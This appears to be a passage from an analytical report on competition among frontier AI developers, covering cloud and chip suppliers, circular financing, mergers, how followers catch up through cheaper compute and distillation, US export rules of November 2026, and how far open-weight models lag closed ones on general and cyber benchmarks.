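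An exclusive contract stops a developer from using other suppliers. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when the arrangement ended as OpenAI's demand grew. OpenAI now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Microsoft still did well, since OpenAI committed in October 2025 to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

Google has the most complete set of inputs. It designs chips, runs data centres, sells cloud services and trains its own frontier models. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, about three quarters of Google's computing power comes from its own TPU chips, so its AI lab largely avoids Nvidia's markup. Google could also refuse to rent TPUs to competitors.

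In September, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers publish and download most open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to all chips and clouds. The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

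### Why suppliers still sell to rivals

Google sells computing power to its AI competitors. About half of its computing power for AI goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic and Meta. SpaceX, which also competes with Anthropic, agreed to rent it an entire data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. *'The Gang's All Here' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes Anthropic as SpaceX's biggest customer.

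Cloud companies rent chips to competing AI developers because idle chips earn nothing, and a developer that one company turns away can go to another. This holds only while several cloud companies compete and rental income is worth more to them than a lead in AI. If Google came to believe that one more year of training would put it permanently ahead, it might keep all its chips. No public evidence suggests that any supplier has done this yet.

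Owning chips has not guaranteed a lead. Google owns the most chips, yet until this autumn it ranked well behind the leaders. Anthropic used about two thirds as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025 and has since overtaken it. Moonshot is only about three months behind the leaders, although Chinese companies own few of the world's chips. Some Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, which a US rule of November 2026 now restricts.

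More kinds of company are also buying chips. In Nvidia's latest quarter, hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion on its data-centre products, and other customers, including smaller clouds, spent $47.5 billion. The other customers' spending had nearly tripled in a year, which implies the hyperscalers' share fell from about 69 percent to 56 percent. But some of the smaller clouds' computing still goes to large developers. CoreWeave, for example, rents to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

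The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that cloud providers are best placed to profit from AI because developers need more and more computing power. But cloud providers that profit from every developer have a reason to keep several in business.

### Suppliers that invest in their own customers

In circular finance, a supplier gives money to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products. In November 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. In return, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing running on Nvidia's chips in Microsoft's cloud (Constellation Research, *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*).

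Investing in a customer can be a sensible way to finance one that is short of cash but has good prospects, but it makes demand harder to judge. If Nvidia invested $10 billion in a developer that spent all of it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia would report $10 billion in sales and about $7.5 billion in gross profit, but the money would have been its own. If the developer then failed, Nvidia would lose both its investment and a customer. In October 2026 Nvidia was also discussing whether to guarantee a customer's loans, according to *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers* (Linford, 2026). Nvidia would have to pay under such a guarantee only if the customer could not.

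Until recently, investors were reassured that large technology companies were paying for most of the boom out of profits (Fortune, 2026), but that is changing. Amazon's capital spending exceeded $77 billion in the third quarter, more than twice its cash flow, according to Linford. Parekh cites a CNBC report that put Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after such spending, at minus $42.4 billion.

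Expectations about cost have changed quickly. tmychow estimated that a leading model in 2028 would need a data centre costing $152 billion to $304 billion, and thought this would strain even Microsoft. Amazon now spends about $152 billion in two quarters. A developer also doesn't have to pay for the whole data centre, because the owner can rent it to other customers before and after a training run.

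In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the financing of AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It put the total potential exposure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX at just over $4 trillion (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). That figure counts obligations such as existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not a forecast of losses. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that AI-related bonds from hyperscalers will exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 total and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

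The Bank is concerned about financial stability, but circular finance also affects how many developers there are. During the boom it probably increases the number, because Nvidia gains from having many customers and would lose if a company with its own chips, such as Google, won the whole market. In a downturn it could make several developers fail together, since they depend on the same few investors and suppliers.

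### Mergers and new developers since 2024

Takeovers among model developers have been rare so far. More often, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its staff without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection AI. The start-up still exists and its investors get some money back, but it usually stops competing to build leading models.

| Date | Companies | What happened |
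|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection AI | Licence and hiring, $650 million |
| June 2024 | Amazon and Adept | Licence and hiring |
| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | Licence and hiring, a reported $2.7 billion |
| August 2024 | AMD and Silo AI | AMD bought the Finnish developer for about $665 million |
| Early 2026 | SpaceX and xAI | SpaceX bought xAI, also owned largely by Elon Musk |

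None of these deals combined two leading developers. Four involved developers below the frontier, and the fifth moved a well-known developer into a richer company with the same controlling owner. In its largest deal, in June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a supplier that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its AI laboratory.

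New developers appeared over the same period. Amazon, a rich cloud company, began building its own models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. Nvidia has invested in all three start-ups. tmychow reports that the venture capital firm Sequoia has backed OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI, among others, and takes this as a sign that investors don't know who will win.

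The number of developers with billions of dollars has not clearly fallen since 2024, though no start-up founded since then has reached the frontier. Money has been easy to raise throughout this period, so the record is a poor guide to what would happen if the money ran out.

### What a bust could do

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a collapse in AI investment could cause the consolidation that the boom has not. He says dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals, as happened with the railways, unless regulators act beforehand. In an earlier article, which PYMNTS summarised, he argued that AI was already consolidating around companies that control data, computing and distribution.

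American railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and construction peaked at nearly 5 percent of GDP, according to Fortune. The track was still useful after the companies that built it failed, so anyone with money could gain control of it cheaply. J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

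AI investment is large enough to make the comparison reasonable. By Klein's figures, American spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, about double its average from 2009 to 2024. But some developers are far more exposed than others.

Google, Meta and Amazon have profitable businesses outside AI, so they are more likely to be buyers. Anthropic would be hard to buy because it was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November, according to the Associated Press. Even after a 90 percent fall, it would cost about as much as the largest takeovers in history. Its revenue was also approaching an annual rate of $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has similar revenue but loses nearly $11 billion a quarter, so it is more vulnerable if investors stop funding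 it. Start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines depend mainly on investors and would probably be the first to sell. Their sale would reduce the number of possible challengers but not the number of leaders.

Long contracts make even a company with high revenue vulnerable. According to AIStockWire, Anthropic cannot cancel $441.7 billion of its computing contracts except in limited cases, such as a serious breach by the supplier. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments would last about eleven years. If sales fell sharply, Anthropic would still owe large sums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and creditors often end up owning a company that cannot pay. Ownership could then change without a takeover bid, which is the closest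 parallel to the railways.

A bust severe enough to bankrupt a leading developer would also put its suppliers in financial trouble, leaving fewer companies able to buy the developer. All of Oracle's roughly $300 billion in contracts comes from OpenAI, and Amazon is already spending more than it earns.

Merger law would also hinder a rescue by a rival. The 2023 US merger guidelines presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so a firm with 25 percent of the market that bought one with 5 percent would add 250 points. Railway financiers faced much weaker rules, since Congress did not pass a law specifically on mergers until 1914.

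However, the law makes an exception for failing firms. The merging companies have to show that the target is about to fail, that it could not recover through bankruptcy, and that no other available buyer would do less harm to competition. A small developer with little revenue could easily meet the bankruptcy condition, but a leader with tens of billions in revenue would struggle to, because a court could cut its debts and let it carry on. Companies can also use licence and hiring deals to take on a developer's staff without a formal takeover. Regulators can still examine these deals. Britain's CMA treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger in 2024 but allowed it to stand.

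A bust would also make it cheaper to enter the market. Data centres that lost their main customers would have to rent out their chips at lower prices, and researchers from failed companies would be looking for work. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could be like abandoned railway track, since people can keep building on them after the companies that trained them have gone. But chips lose value within a few years as better ones appear, so newcomers would have to raise money soon after a crash, when investors are least willing to provide it.

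## How followers catch up

A developer that can wait a few months needs far less money than the leader. Training methods improve and chips get cheaper, so each level of capability costs less over time. Rivals also learn how the leader built its model, and they can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. These advantages help explain how Moonshot has stayed about three months behind, although Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power.

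### What a smaller training run gives up

Under Goldstein and Salib's power law, each gain in performance takes far more computation than the last. This makes leading expensive, but it also means that a developer with much less computation can build a model that is only slightly less capable.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale, on which GPT-4 has 1.60 points and GPT-5 has 2.65. Capability on this scale rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

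C = k ln F + b

C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in a generation share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Ten times the compute raises ln F by 2.3, so it adds about 0.39 points to C.

The best models gained about 0.55 points a year. Dividing a gap in points by 0.55 turns it into time.

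| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Gap in points | Lag with equally good methods |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.12 | 2.5 months |
| One fifth | 0.27 | 6 months |
| One tenth | 0.39 | 8.5 months |
| One hundredth | 0.77 | 17 months |

These lags are rough estimates. The three Llama generations gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, so the lag for a tenth of the compute could be between 6 and 10 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found a similar straight line in models from Meta and Alibaba, which supports the general shape.

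The gap may matter more to customers than its length in months implies. The same researchers found that a model's score on their scale tracks the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a person would need. By their formula, a model 0.39 points ahead can handle tasks about four times as long. A follower with a tenth of the compute would be less than a year behind, but its model would still be useless for some of the work that the leader's customers pay for.

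### Is an equal model cheap six months later?

Goldstein and Salib make the stronger claim that a model as good as the leader's is cheap to train six months later. They cite the power law and better training methods. But the power law implies only that a slightly worse model is cheap to train, so the case for an equal one depends on the better methods.

Their evidence on methods comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied how well some 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They described a model's prediction error L with a scaling law:

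L = A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Better methods make a model perform as if it had more parameters and more training text, so the researchers modeled the effective N and D as growing each year and estimated the growth rates. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so if better methods make the effective N and D each double every 16 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

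One estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the price of computing stays the same, matching a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $595 million after six months, $354 million after a year and $125 million after two years.

Waiting six months saves about two fifths of the cost, and the cost takes nearly 27 months to fall to a tenth. The researchers estimated that the cost halves every 5 to 14 months or so, which means a $1 billion cost would fall to between $435 million and $743 million after six months. Few start-ups could pay even the lower figure.

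Goldstein and Salib also ask what would have happened if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months. They conclude that a competitor could have built a second line much more cheaply "a few years" later. That is consistent with the halving rate, but a lag of a few years is a weaker claim than a lag of six months.

Their claim looks more reasonable if the follower's cost is compared with that of the leader's next model. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At constant prices, a leader that spent $1 billion six months ago would now be spending about $2.2 billion. A follower could match the older model for $595 million, about 27 percent of the leader's new budget. The saving is real, but the follower would only match a capability that the leader is about to replace.

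### Newer estimates are faster and less certain

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), published estimates of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year range from threefold to sixtyfold. An eight-month halving time is at the slow end, at about 2.8-fold a year. The 2025 benchmark study gives a central estimate of sixfold, with results from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama generation is used to set k.

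Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. The essay describes the evidence as weak, including a 2024 study its author worked on. That study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower, or substantially faster.

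The highest figures come from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks directly at followers. For each level on an Artificial Analysis index, Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most.

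The individual lines ranged from a twofold fall a year to a 30,000-fold one, and a critic replied that such scattered results made the method unreliable. The critic also suspected that two models that used unusually large amounts of compute were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average dropped to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted this but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests. But the critic expected the least compute needed to reach a given level to fall about 13-fold in a year, which was not far from Scher's estimate.

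| Estimate | Fall per year | $1 billion model after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | $595 million | $354 million | $125 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | $408 million | $167 million | $28 million |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | $316 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Scher, median | 16 times | $250 million | $63 million | $4 million |
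| Scher, weighted average | 60 times | $129 million | $17 million | $0.3 million |

Only the last row comes close to making an equal model cheap within six months, and it reflects more than better methods because Scher's figures include models trained on the answers of stronger models (distillation). The 2024 study covers only the main stage of training on text, so it leaves out most of what distillation contributes.

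### Cheaper chips

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in computation per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a lower figure of about 1.3. With an eight-month halving time, these rates cut the cost of the $1 billion model to $485–522 million after six months and $236–272 million after twelve.

Hardware therefore adds a little to the saving in the first year and more later. It is less dependable than better methods because a shortage can raise prices. The 30 percent rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 would have cancelled a year's gain at the lower rate.

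### GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3

In Goldstein and Salib's main example, the reported training cost fell nearly twentyfold, from over $100 million for GPT-4 to just over $5 million for DeepSeek-V3. The two models came out about 21 months apart. If better methods halve training costs every eight months, they alone would have cut the cost by a factor of about 6.2 in that time, to about $16 million, roughly three times DeepSeek-V3's reported cost.

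Cheaper chips close part of the gap. Computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, or 1.6 to 2 over 21 months, which lowers the predicted cost to between $8 million and $10 million. GPT-4 may also have cost less to train than the usual estimate. tmychow puts the cost at around $63 million, and the same calculation from that figure predicts $5 million to $6.5 million, which matches DeepSeek's number.

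That match is partly luck, because V3 was a much better model than GPT-4, so the cost of equalling GPT-4 must have fallen further than the comparison shows. The eight-month rate may be too slow for this period. At the sixfold annual rate in the 2025 study, better methods alone would cut the cost about 23-fold over 21 months, slightly more than the reported fall.

The biggest problem is that the $5 million leaves out DeepSeek's research. Suppose, for illustration, that DeepSeek spent $9 on research for every $1 on the final run. A company starting from scratch would then have needed about $50 million. If OpenAI spent in the same proportion, GPT-4 would have cost $1 billion, and the twentyfold ratio would be unchanged. The proportions may differ, though, because followers get some of their research free from the leaders.

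The six months and the low cost also come from different comparisons. Goldstein and Salib's example of a six-month lag is V3 following GPT-4o, but they compare V3's cost with that of the original GPT-4, a much older OpenAI model. V3 is therefore good evidence that it had become cheap to match a model almost two years old, but much weaker evidence that it had become cheap to match one six months old.

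### What followers learn from leaders

Followers do not have to do all the research themselves, because methods spread. In 2022, for example, researchers at DeepMind published a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which any developer could then use. By the 2024 study's calculations, this change cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of two to four at the scale of leading models.

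Other methods spread when people change jobs. tmychow compares AI labs with trading firms, which can bar departing staff from joining a competitor for up to three years and have sued over stolen methods. California prohibits noncompete agreements, so an AI researcher there can leave one lab for a rival.

Followers gain from a leader's work even when no details leak. Once a leader shows that a result is possible, others know that the effort is worth making. They may also learn which ideas to skip. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", and the leader has to pay for the large tests that reveal this.

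### Distillation

In distillation, a developer gives a stronger model many questions and tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers are better training material than ordinary web text because they are cleaner and the developer can target the skills its model lacks. If the answers include the stronger model's reasoning steps, the weaker model can learn those as well as the results. Companies also distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

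Training a small model on a larger model's outputs can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger BERT while using 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. That 3 percent does not include training BERT itself. A follower's low training cost likewise leaves out what the leader paid to train the model that supplies the answers.

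Collecting the answers costs little by comparison. Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, an invented figure, all the answers would cost about $1.8 million at the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic now charges for its best public model.

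Distillation helps a follower approach the model it copies, but does much less to help it overtake that model. Epoch AI notes that distillation lowers the compute needed for capabilities that some model already has, without giving access to higher ones. It therefore tends to increase the number of followers but not the number of leaders. Leaders can also make their models harder to copy, but they can't control the use of better methods once a paper has published them.

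### Efficiency also helps the leaders

Better training methods let more developers afford a given level of performance, and they let every developer, including the leaders, get more from the compute it already has. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2024) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. Because of the second, developers with the most compute can keep reaching new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

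The formula C = k ln F + b shows why both happen together. If every developer adopts the same improvements, b rises by about 0.3 points a year for all of them. A developer that could not quite afford to match GPT-4 last year can do so this year. But a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute still trails by 0.39 points, or about eight and a half months. The follower gets closer only if it gets more compute or improves its methods faster than the leader does, which leaks and distillation can help it do.

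Leaders may gain more than followers from the same idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10^15 FLOP of training compute, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer to perform equally well. At 30 times that scale, it needed 26 times as much. A developer with a large compute budget therefore saved proportionally more compute by switching to the transformer than one with a small budget.

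The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, while the largest runs now exceed 10^26, so the pattern may not hold for current models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that if it does hold, much of the measured progress in lowering costs came from using a few good methods with ever more compute. A follower that could not increase its compute would also miss some of that progress.

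### The squeeze of November 2026

Two of the four routes became harder for Chinese developers in late 2026. BIS (2026), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, released a rule on 15 November to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by renting the chips in other countries. The rule took effect four days later.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already providing such computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

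*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the limit for a data centre, or a group of linked ones, at about 750 H100 chips. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in training. At 40 percent of that speed, 750 of them would take about five months to do 3.8 × 10^24 operations, the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025. A run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years. The limit therefore allows a developer to train models like the efficient Chinese ones of 2025, but not frontier models.

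Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and that one unnamed source partly blamed the safeguards. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size.

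Moonshot trains its models on rented computers abroad, and Cornelißen reports that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive to developing Kimi K3. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need twelve or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. Constantin reports that Moonshot has started to distil models from Google and Meta, is looking for more capacity in Europe, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI is less exposed to the chip rule because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

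Less frequent releases would make Moonshot's average lag longer even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If the frontier moves steadily, each model is three months behind at release, and releases are six months apart, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. With a year between releases, it grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine.

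Losing compute would add to this. If Moonshot's compute stood still for a year while the leaders' grew fivefold, Moonshot would have a fifth of its former share and would fall about six more months behind, according to the table of lags. This estimate assumes its methods kept improving at the usual rate, which might be optimistic without distillation.

If the lags grow in 2027, comparing them across companies should help show why. The chip rule affects Moonshot more than Z.AI, so if Moonshot fell much further behind than Z.AI, the most likely cause would be reduced access to computing power. If both fell behind by about the same amount, the distillation safeguards would be a better explanation. But if American followers such as Amazon, which the chip rule doesn't cover, also lost ground, the leaders might simply have sped up.

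A longer lag would also weaken Goldstein and Salib's expectation that fast followers can keep competing indefinitely. It would suggest that followers had stayed close partly by using the leaders' models and American chips, which companies and governments can withhold. If the lag stayed the same despite the restrictions, better methods and Chinese hardware would probably be enough to keep followers close. A late release of GLM-5.5 would not by itself show that the lag had grown, because a model released three months late may be better than the one Z.AI had planned for November.

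## Open-weight models and how far behind they are

Moonshot and Z.AI both publish the weights of their best models. A delay to Kimi K4 or GLM-5.5 would therefore hold back people who run these companies' models on their own machines, as well as paying customers. A company behind the frontier often has good business reasons to give away its model weights, even after an expensive training run.

### Why a company gives away its model

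In July 2026 Moonshot paused subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Cloud companies and large customers that download the weights run the model on their own chips, so it reaches people Moonshot would have had to turn away. Publishing the weights probably also attracts customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that privately run models send no data back to their developers.

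Moonshot gave itself a short head start on Kimi K3.1 Pro by starting sales on 23 October and releasing the weights twelve days later, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

A company may also publish its model's weights to undercut rivals. Suppose a follower could earn $200 million a year from a closed model, because most customers prefer the leader's. Publishing the weights would cost it at most that amount. If the free model forces a leader with $10 billion in annual sales to cut its prices by 5 percent, the leader loses $500 million that it could have spent on its next model. The follower doesn't receive that money, so this makes most sense for a company with other income. Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, was the obvious example. Its licence for the Llama models also required companies with more than 700 million monthly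 users to ask permission, so its largest rivals could not simply adopt them.

Some companies sell something that a free model makes more valuable. Amazon earns money when customers rent its servers to run Ergo, and Nvidia, which publishes its own models, sells the chips. Moonshot charges twice as much for a version of K3.1 Pro that answers two to three times as fast.

### What a release spreads

Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of Moonshot's announcement. At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 18 chips, or three eight-chip servers. A medium-sized company or a university could afford that, but most individuals could not. Epoch AI's *Open-weight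 models*, an index of its research, lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year.

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about nine months to do this, not counting failed experiments. Some closed models have taken far more. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, released nine months earlier, is about 50 times as high, though Epoch labels it speculative.

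People who download a model can also train it further, and K3.1 Pro is an example of how much that can add. Moonshot made it from the same base as K3, without repeating the main stage of training on text, mostly by adding a lot of reinforcement learning (practice on tasks with automatic scoring). Anyone with the K3 weights could in principle have tried the same thing, but they would have needed a large computing budget and thousands of well-designed practice tasks, which don't come with the weights. Moonshot did publish a technical report on K3, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so some of the method spread too.

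A published model may also be weaker than the one its developer could have released. Moonshot took cybersecurity material out of K3.1 Pro's training because it planned to publish the weights. The score on Moonshot's own test of writing software exploits fell from 90.5 to 81.0 percent.

### Three months, four months or 64 days

Researchers generally measure the capability lag of open-weight models by choosing a test, finding the best open-weight model's score, and checking when closed models reached that level.

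In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The estimate is based on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The gap sometimes closed completely. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

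Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the best closed model had last been level with it or behind. To allow for noise, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test scores, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

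The rule for ties can change the measured lag by months because closed models improve in jumps. For example, the best closed model might score 110 and come out on 1 April, and an open-weight model might score 109 on 1 July. The lag is then zero if the rule treats one point as noise, and three months if the rule is strict.

Epoch's scores suggest that the looser rule is generous. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The rise from three months to four is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate, so it is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind.

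Raschka uses a simpler method that doesn't account for noise. For each open-weight model, he counts the days between the release of its weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index.

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
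| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days |

These figures give the lag on the day of release. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old on 4 November. Nobody had published stronger weights by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. If measured on the day Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro, the lag was only 52 days.

### One model, several lags

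Government testers have measured narrower skills, especially in cybersecurity. AISI gave two open-weight models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, then had them attack simulated company networks. The largest network attack described takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also measured general ability.

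| Model | General ability | Short cyber tasks | Simulated network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 8 months (CAISI) | 5 months (AISI) | Over 7 months (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months (CAISI) | 4 months (AISI) | Almost 7 months (AISI) |

The eight-month lag for DeepSeek comes from CAISI (2026), which tested the model soon after its release. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found the model comparable to GPT-5.2 in general ability and to the newer Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2's lag behind the frontier was therefore about two months shorter in cybersecurity than in general ability.

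Verdicts on Kimi K3 varied even more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relies mainly on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and where K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, put the remaining gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks". Raschka's method gives 95 days. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and said it was at least four, partly because K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

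*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) tested K3 on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The strongest models turned an average of 20 of the flaws into attacks that take control of the engine, while K3 did this with none of them. In a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its lower average on that test partly reflects lower reliability.

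Open-weight models look closer to closed models on public benchmarks than on private ones. A comparison from about May 2026 used 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. For several score thresholds on each benchmark, it measured how long after a closed model an open-weight model reached the same threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The latest lags were 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

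The likely explanation is that developers tune their models to tests they can see, and that some questions end up in the training data. Chinese developers may do more of this, or have less varied feedback from business customers. But two things probably exaggerate the gap on private tests. Testers who want to keep their questions secret run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set the models up badly. And OpenAI had access to one of the private tests, which may have helped closed models cross some thresholds early.

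K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. When Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests a few days later, K3.1 Pro dropped to 46, behind the best models from OpenAI and Google, while Opus 5.5 still scored 58.

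Whether the lag is growing also depends on the test. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached its estimate using a different index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the general lag had been growing since January 2025. Two to four months is a fair estimate for tests that developers know well, but six months or more is a better estimate for unfamiliar or very hard work.

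### Models that outsiders have not seen

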